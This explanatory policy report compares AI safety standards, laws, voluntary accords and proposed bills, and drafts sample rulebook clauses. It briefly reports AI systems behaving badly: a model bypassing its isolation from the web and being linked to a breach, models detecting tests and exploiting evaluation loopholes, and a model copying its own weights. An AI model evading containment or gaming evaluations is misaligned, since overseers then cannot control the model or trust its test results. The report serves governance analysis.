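# A Shared Rulebook for AI Safety: Contents, Safety Validation, Adoption and Legal Force

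## What a shared AI rulebook is

A shared AI rulebook would be one set of AI safety standards that every serious developer and government adopts, including standards for showing that a system is safe enough to release. No such rulebook exists as of December 2026. Companies write their own safety policies, some governments have passed laws that partly overlap, and standards bodies have published documents on parts of the subject.

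A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. When a company finishes training one, its staff must decide what to test it for, who should see the results and whether to release it. If the company sets its own rules, they will turn to its safety framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

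Suppose Company A and Company B have equally capable models, and each tests whether its model can break into a practice computer network. Company A allows one attempt at each task, while Company B allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. A model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts will score about 10% at Company A and about 65% at Company B, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or roughly 35%. If Company A's framework permits release below 20% and Company B's requires a delay above 50%, Company A releases its model and Company B waits. An outsider who sees only the two scores will wrongly conclude that Company B has the more dangerous model.

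Under a common rulebook, both companies would run the same tasks with the same number of attempts and report to the same kind of reviewer. They would also apply the same threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the rulebook requires a particular action. The threshold might still be too high or too low, but everyone could see what it was, and two equally capable models would lead to the same decision.

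Developers already face choices like this. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary arrangement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

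### Who follows a standard, and who checks

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it. A deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it for a particular purpose, such as a hospital summarising patients' notes. One company can be both.

Lawmakers have found "frontier model" harder to define, and they mostly use training computation as a stand-in for capability. California's law on frontier models, S.B. 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer has annual revenue of at least $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, and lets the European AI Office add smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above the Californian threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more above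 the European one. A rulebook would therefore apply to three models or about eighteen, depending on which threshold it used.

A standard is a published document that states requirements or methods. Companies follow it by choice unless a law, contract or regulator makes it compulsory. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. A company can do this itself or have an outside body do it. Certification means that an outside body has done the check and confirmed the result in writing. Accreditation means that another body has confirmed that the certifier is competent to do this work.

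ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, is an example of the whole chain from standard to certifier to accreditation body. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation service, accredited BSI, the British standards body, to certify organisations to the standard, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers matters such as how long an audit should take and when to withdraw a certificate. Accreditation bodies use it as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* page.

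### Why a certified company can have an unsafe model

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. ISO (2023) describes such a system as the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its development, provision or use of AI. The organisation plans, carries out the plan, checks the results and acts on what it finds. Companies of any size in any industry can use the standard only because it does not specify what a particular AI application must achieve.

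A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, specifies a drop test and the maximum shock that may reach the head. A factory can train its staff, keep perfect records and investigate every complaint, and still sell a helmet that fails the test. An equivalent standard for a frontier model would have to specify a test, the conditions for running it and the passing result.

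An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an auditor found a working management system, but it contains no test results for any model. Each organisation sets its own objectives, so two certified developers may accept different amounts of risk. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department, so a developer could certify its customer service department without an audit of the team that trains its frontier models.

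Testing an AI system can expose problems that a review of documents alone could miss, as a small experiment showed. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt a facial emotion recognition system from an art installation and assessed it themselves against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version came with too little data on race and age to judge whether it worked equally well for different groups. Technical tests then revealed reliability problems. The system was modest, and they assessed only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. But a frontier model can fail in far more ways, which makes reviewing documents an even weaker substitute for testing it.

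The management standard is still useful because an auditor can check whether a developer has put someone in charge of risk and keeps records of its tests. A developer that does neither is unlikely to test its models well.

### How a standard is written

Standards bodies differ in their procedures, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* identifies six common stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and later review. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, follow a detailed version of this sequence. Each ISO member chooses how far to take part in a given committee. Participating members vote, while observing members can only comment and advise.

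A project begins with a proposal, often from a national body, and a vote that normally lasts 12 weeks. Under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve. Four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also supply experts. A no vote counts only if the member gives its reasons.

The experts form a working group and write successive drafts. According to ISO, they act as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Once they agree on a text, the committee's members have at least eight weeks to comment. The revised draft then goes to all of ISO's national members for three months of voting and comment, while they consult companies and other interested groups at home. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. A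 final two-month vote has the same requirements.

Committees aim for consensus throughout, which under the ISO/IEC procedures "requires the resolution of substantial objections". A committee is supposed to work through serious technical objections before it votes, but consensus does not require unanimity, and a country can still lose the vote.

Voting and comment periods usually take about ten months in total, not counting drafting. The Directives allow a project 36 months to reach the final vote, which can be extended once by up to a year. A standard that used the full 36 months and reached its final vote in December 2026 would have started in December 2023, more than two years before the release of Mythos. Standards bodies generally review a published standard at least every five years, although the AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need more frequent revision. This pace is tolerable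 for definitions and management duties but poorly suited to tests of frontier models, whose abilities can change in months.

### What ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and CAISI do

ISO and IEC publish international standards, and their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC cannot compel anyone to use the standard.

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, are more closely tied to law. The European Commission asked them to write standards to support the AI Act, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 is writing them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these harmonised standards, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes the company meets the duties the standard covers. An ISO/IEC text can also become a European standard. The Slovenian standards institute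 published ISO/IEC 42001 as one in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* page. Adoption as a European standard does not bring the presumption without a citation in the Official Journal.

The harmonised standards for the AI Act are late. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission has since revised its original deadline for the standards. Autischer and colleagues found the set still incomplete in 2026, so companies are unsure exactly which specifications they will have to meet.

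The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the one now on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change followed a presidential order to rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reports on the order's effects at another agency in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

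CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with their developers. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to examine models before release, according to CSIS. Its drafting process is simpler than ISO's because it needs no international ballot. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft on how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments until 22 February.

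According to the NIST page, one of CAISI's duties is to work with NIST to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". This aim is in tension with the idea of a shared rulebook, because a government that holds it has good reason to support a common rulebook written by its own experts, but much less reason to accept one from elsewhere.

### The case for common rules

One of the two reasons supporters usually give for a common rulebook is that it would make evidence of safety comparable. The example of Company A and Company B shows what can happen without comparable evidence. But a common test can be flawed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If every developer relied on the same flawed test, they would all miss a danger that someone using a different test might catch.

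The other reason for a shared rulebook is to reduce conflict between national rules. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine call for a safety framework that is published in some form, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them. They differ on the details. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California and Illinois typically allow 15 days. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Illinois requires an outside evaluation of the model, California only requires developers to disclose whether they used one, and the EU code requires one, with exceptions.

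People can reasonably disagree about how much harm these differences do. A developer can often satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, so much of the conflict comes down to cost and legal work. CSIS also values the variety among American states because it tests different approaches that federal lawmakers could learn from. It calls the measures that everyone accepts a minimum common denominator. Those measures don't include outside evaluation, so a rulebook limited to them would lack one of the best ways to get evidence that people outside the company can trust.

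The newest common rules for developers are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Their target dates for control standards fall in January, after the deadline for hiring auditors.

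## How a rulebook differs from binding code

Binding code here means rules that a public authority can enforce, such as a statute or a regulation, whereas companies may have no legal duty to follow a rulebook. There are several degrees of legal force between the two, and a rule can move through all of them, from rulebook to binding code, without a change of wording.

Suppose a rule requires companies to test models for cyberattack capability before release and add safeguards above a threshold. Company A sets the threshold at 20% of the tasks on a practice network, and its new model solves 30%. The safeguard, a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computer systems, needs six more weeks of work, and a competitor will launch on Monday. Whether the rule delays Company A's release depends on who may depart from it, who would find out, and what the consequences would be.

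### Company policies and voluntary standards

If the rule appears only in Company A's own policy, the company's executives can waive it or raise the threshold to 35% within days. Employees would probably notice, but the public would find out only if the company published its results or someone talked to a journalist. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The usual consequence of breaking an internal policy is embarrassment. Publishing the policy adds a little legal risk, because US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims, and advertising a safeguard the company does not use may count as deceptive.

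A company does not control the text of a voluntary standard. Company A cannot raise a threshold that an ISO committee chose, but it can stop following the standard. If an outside body has certified the company, an auditor may notice at the next visit and withdraw the certificate. Company A could still launch on Monday, but it would lose the customers who insisted on a certificate.

European law gives some voluntary standards more weight. Article 40 of the AI Act attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, which mostly changes who has to prove what. If a company follows such a standard, it can point to the standard to show that it meets the law, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why that is not enough. Companies may still ignore the standard, but they then have the extra work of showing, with their own arguments and evidence, that they meet the general wording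 of the law.

Company A cannot use this route yet. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves out general-purpose models. The standards for high-risk systems are also late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties they support, most of which were due to start in August 2026. Under the proposal, those duties would start by December 2027 at the latest for systems like the job-screening software, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

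### Signing the EU code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. The article contains no cyberattack test and no threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that turns these broad duties into practical steps for companies. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

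The Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, while a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Signing does not bring the presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, and under the Code's terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to show, and it may also lead to some leniency, since the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

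If Company A signed the Code and then launched on Monday without its filter, the European AI Office would have a good chance of finding out, because signatories send it a report on each model's risks. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but Company A would lose its main evidence that it meets Article 55, and it would still have to meet that article if it withdrew its signature. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

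### State laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing its thresholds and safeguards, and to comply with it. The law sets no cyberattack threshold itself, but if Company A's published framework has the 20% threshold, launching at 30% without the filter breaks the law. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

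However, Company A can lawfully change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could raise the threshold to 35% on Friday, launch on Monday, and publish its reasons weeks later. The law makes this harder to hide, because a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and employees who report serious dangers are protected. But punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to make vague ones, since a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than one with a number in it.

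New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would risk up to $600 million under the EU formula, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

Illinois adds a better way of finding out: its law, S.B. 315, requires developers to use an outside evaluator. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's bill had the same requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was not in the text the governor signed, while California's legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. If Company A had to use an outside evaluator, at least one person outside the company would see its 30% score. Otherwise, the Attorney General depends on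 the company's own summary, a whistleblower or an incident.

CSIS finds that the most burdensome state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. S.B. 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), is content with the result and calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. He also warns against "policy creep", meaning states adding further requirements of their own.

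### A licence before release

Under a licensing regime, Company A would send its test results to an authority and wait for approval. Nobody at the company could lawfully waive the rule. The authority would see the 30% score before any customer used the model, and releasing without approval would be illegal even if no harm followed. If the authority were slow, the company would have to hold back its product, whereas in California a slow Attorney General delays a penalty.

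No US statute requires such a licence for frontier models, but federal practice has moved some way towards one. The arrangement that the White House settled for in June 2026 is voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) says it reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment, officials log access in detail, and even the developer's employees have limited use of it. A company that declined would know that the government has other powers. On 12 June, CSIS reports, officials used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

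A voluntary review can also put pressure on companies outside it. Fortune reports that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and describes a full licensing law as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but a company that refuses the review today can still legally release its model.

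### Software enforcement

Software enforcement means using software to block an action. Company A could build its release system to hold back any model scoring above 20% until the filter is running. The filter is another example, since it blocks a user's request without punishing anyone.

An engineer with the right permissions can still depart from the rule by changing the 20% to 35%. If the system keeps a log that the engineer cannot edit, other people will find out. Any consequences then have to come from an employer, a contract or a law. Software enforcement is hard for most people to get around, but its owner can easily remove it unless a statute or licence requires them to keep it.

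A model may also get around the code meant to bind it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Unlike a law, which stays in force after someone breaks it, a filter no longer works once a model has bypassed it.

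Software is also bad at judgement. It can compare a score with 20%, but it cannot determine whether a safeguard is adequate. A filter that blocks requests for attack code will also block a hospital's security team testing its own network. If Company A publishes the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

### The White House Accord

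Donald Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but legally it is close to a company policy. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which calls for four layers of controls and audits from each company.

The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are also supposed to keep models from hacking other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

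Under the accord, Company A would have to monitor its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the accord sets no threshold for that ability and no point at which the company must delay a release. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could confirm that Company A ran every test as planned, and the company could still release a model that scored 30%.

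The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", Basu reports. Deutscher notes that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, so they were partly promising to continue what they were already doing. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write safety standards, and they accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

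The dates the companies set in December also cover the internal team and a timetable for the technical controls, both due by the end of that month. The promise about board oversight is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had completed an assessment.

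### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would go much further, though none is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
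| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, voluntary | Proposed | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who examines the model | An auditor the company hires | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, release needs approval | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

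Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so Company A would probably keep its own threshold. An independent organisation would examine the model, and the government could step in if it judged the model dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported on 3 December, is a licensing bill, so Company A could not launch the model without approval.

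Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model even before Company A used it internally, and the model would have to meet standards the government wrote. Developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's network during a test. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' outline includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

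The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, its testing regime would begin in July 2028. The act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and it has just one, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

The original FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. They would set a common minimum, and California or Illinois could still demand more. This would protect stricter states from a weak federal law, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

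### How voluntary standards harden

A standard can become hard to refuse without any new AI law, most simply through a contract. A bank that buys access to Company A's model can insist on a clause promising that the company has run the standard's cyberattack test. If the company skips the test, the bank can cancel or claim damages. Banks have a reason to ask for this, since the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, as PYMNTS reports. But usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a hospital attacked by someone misusing Company A's model cannot sue on the bank's clause.

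When the customer is a government, the same kind of clause can apply across a whole industry. NIST's guidelines for protecting sensitive but unclassified information began as a technical publication, and the US Defense Department then wrote them into its contracts. A supplier that falsely says it follows them can be sued for fraud. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence and NASA contracts, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation of California's frontier AI law.

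Insurers can also push companies to follow a standard. An insurer that cannot judge a model's risk itself may ask whether the company meets one, and charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, released its own framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, according to Deutscher. Such pressure works only for losses that insurers are willing to cover, which might well include a leak of customer data but probably not a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer.

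Negligence law applies after harm has happened. A court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done. If every other developer runs a cyberattack test before release and Company A doesn't, Company A will struggle to justify skipping it. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Developers could likewise be negligent even if they all followed the same weak rulebook.

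A legislature can also name a standard in a statute. Texas's AI law gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. California's S.B. 53 is looser and requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Drafters have to choose between citing a fixed edition of a standard and citing the latest version. A fixed edition will go out of date, and for tests of frontier models that could happen within a year. Citing the latest version is probably better for those tests, but it lets a standards body change the effect of a law without a legislative vote, so it matters a great deal who sits on that body's committee.

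### Soft rules or binding ones

The best argument for soft rules is speed. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Soft rules are also easier to correct. If a cyberattack test proves too easy, a company can replace it in a week without waiting for a change in the law.

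But a company can also weaken its rules in a week, and it is most tempted to do so when a rule is about to work against its interests, as with Company A's Monday launch. The accord's speed is also less impressive than it looks, because the companies have promised to hire auditors but have not promised any findings by a given date. Legislators can write laws that allow quick action where it matters most, as the SAFE AI Act's emergency power shows.

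Defenders of soft rules also point out that developers understand their own models better than officials do. This is true of much day-to-day testing but less true of national security, where Lehane argues that federal experts have access to classified systems and other resources that no state can fully match. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only companies have the expertise. An authority can also use a company's knowledge without leaving the decision to the company, for example by placing evaluators inside it.

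The main argument for binding rules is that some companies would not accept voluntary ones. A developer that refuses a soft rule can launch first while its more careful competitors wait six weeks. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said when the SAFE AI outline came out. A legal duty also gives someone outside the company the right to ask what happened and to impose a penalty.

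Binding rules also have gaps. A national law is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its weights online, and S.B. 53's heaviest duties don't apply to developers below its revenue threshold, however capable their models are. A threshold written into a statute may already be wrong when it takes effect. An inspector without the skill to question a test result may check only that the company filed it.

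Most of these objections concern the details of a test, and a statute need not contain those details. It can require Company A to test its model before release, show the results to someone outside the company, and keep its threshold fixed while a launch is pending. A standards body or an agency can then choose the tasks and the threshold, and revise them as models improve. The EU does roughly this. The AI Act sets general duties, and the details are in a code that the EU can revise. S.B. 53 doesn't require a company to keep its threshold fixed while a launch is pending, so Company A could still launch on Monday in California.

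## What the rulebook would contain

Whatever its legal force, a rulebook would have to settle decisions that developers now make alone, such as which models to test, how hard to test them, and what result is bad enough to delay a release. This would take about eleven chapters, and the drafters could draw on many existing documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, none of them Chinese. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a current framework from a single developer. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute that trains its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

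The numbers in the sample clauses below are placeholders, because nobody has yet shown which values are right.

### Coverage and risks

The coverage chapter specifies which models the rules apply to and when they start to apply. The timing matters as much as the choice of models, because a company's staff may use a model for months before its release.

> These rules apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to any smaller model that scores above the listed mark on the listed tests. They apply from the moment the developer first uses the model for anything other than testing.

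The rulebook would then list the dangers that every developer must look for, even if it doubts that its model poses them. The EU Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. In METR's comparison of company policies, the most commonly covered dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

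Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, even though that danger led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. A company can manage a risk outside its main policy, but a shared list would prevent such omissions.

Every developer must assess each covered model for its ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, automate AI research and escape human control. A developer may add risks to this list but may not remove any.

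### Thresholds and tests

The threshold chapter has to establish where the risk levels lie and who sets them. Under the EU Code, companies define their own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin, for example in case tests miss some of the model's abilities. A common rulebook could go further and set the levels itself.

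> If a model solves 20% or more of the tasks in the current cyberattack test, the developer must add the required safeguards before release. At 50% or more, it must also obtain an outside review before using the model internally.

The testing chapter must specify who runs the test, on which version of the model, and with how much effort. A model that refuses every request for attack code will score zero on a cyberattack test, while the same model without its refusals might score 30%. Only seven of the 12 companies METR reviewed commit to elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

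The EU Code is much more detailed here. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, and they need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most tests. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must also give the European AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than a score.

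> The developer must give an independent evaluator at least 20 working days with the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards. The evaluator must allow ten attempts at each task and report every result, including failed runs.

### Safeguards and the security of weights

All 12 companies in METR's comparison have some safeguards against misuse, so the open question is how good those safeguards must be. Anthropic used to define future safety levels by listing required controls, but dropped that approach as too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, using the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard lets developers adopt better safeguards as they are invented, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an argument is strong, and a test with clear criteria for failure would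 be easier to apply.

> The safeguards are adequate if a qualified outside team, working for at least 200 hours, finds no method that gets the model to answer more than 5% of the prohibited requests. The developer must repeat this test every six months.

Those safeguards are useless once someone steals the weights, so the security chapter must specify which attackers the company must be able to keep out. The EU Code requires protection against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company. The company must also guard against its own employees, and against a model that copies its own weights to another computer. Among other measures, it should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and check at least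 every six months who has access.

A budget in euros will go out of date quickly if AI makes hacking cheaper. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels. For its thresholds covering more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level, which is meant to stop most operations by the best-resourced states.

> The developer must protect the weights against ten experienced attackers with six months, €1 million and the best AI tools on public sale, and against its own employees. An outside team must test this protection every year.

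### Documentation, incidents and later changes

The documentation chapter sets out who reads what, and when, so that someone outside the company can follow its reasoning. Signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office a report by the day they release a model. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, by which time the public may have been using the model for three weeks, but it must still send an interim version without delay.

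Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, notes where it has removed material, and shows the complete text to at least 200 employees. These reports cover several models at once and do not have to coincide with a release.

Before release, the developer must give the reviewer the results of every required test, its reasons for considering the model safe enough, and a list of findings that would change that judgment. It must also publish a version of this submission that marks each omission.

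Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident and a deadline. Besides the deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and deaths, the EU Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These initial deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which slightly favours companies that make little effort to find out. The Code reduces this problem by requiring companies to monitor their models and check news and police reports. A final report is due within 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. Near misses get less attention and have no deadline of their own.

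The developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect that its model played a part. It must report a near miss, such as a model leaving its test environment without causing damage, within 15 days.

A model can also become more dangerous after release without any new training, if the company connects it to new tools or lets it use more computing power on each task. At some point the evaluators' original results no longer apply. If a deliberate change seriously weakens the case that a model is safe, the EU Code requires the company to finish a new assessment before selling the changed version. The company must also update its reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

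A company that changes its model every week cannot run a 20-day test each time. The Code therefore reduces some duties for a model that scores no higher on quick benchmarks than one already assessed, as long as the company knows of no other difference that would raise the risk.

The developer must repeat the full tests before giving a released model new tools or more than doubling the computing power it uses per task. For smaller changes, the developer may run the short version, but must run the full tests if the score rises.

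### When to stop, and who decides

According to METR, nine of the 12 companies have conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. But METR counted Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The older policy committed the company to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

In version 3.4, the current one, Anthropic firmly promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can roughly automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Elsewhere the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

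Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that admitting such limits is on balance better than retaining promises the company would not honour. This is a good argument for a shared rulebook, since a company that will stop only if its competitors are equally careful needs a way to know whether they are.

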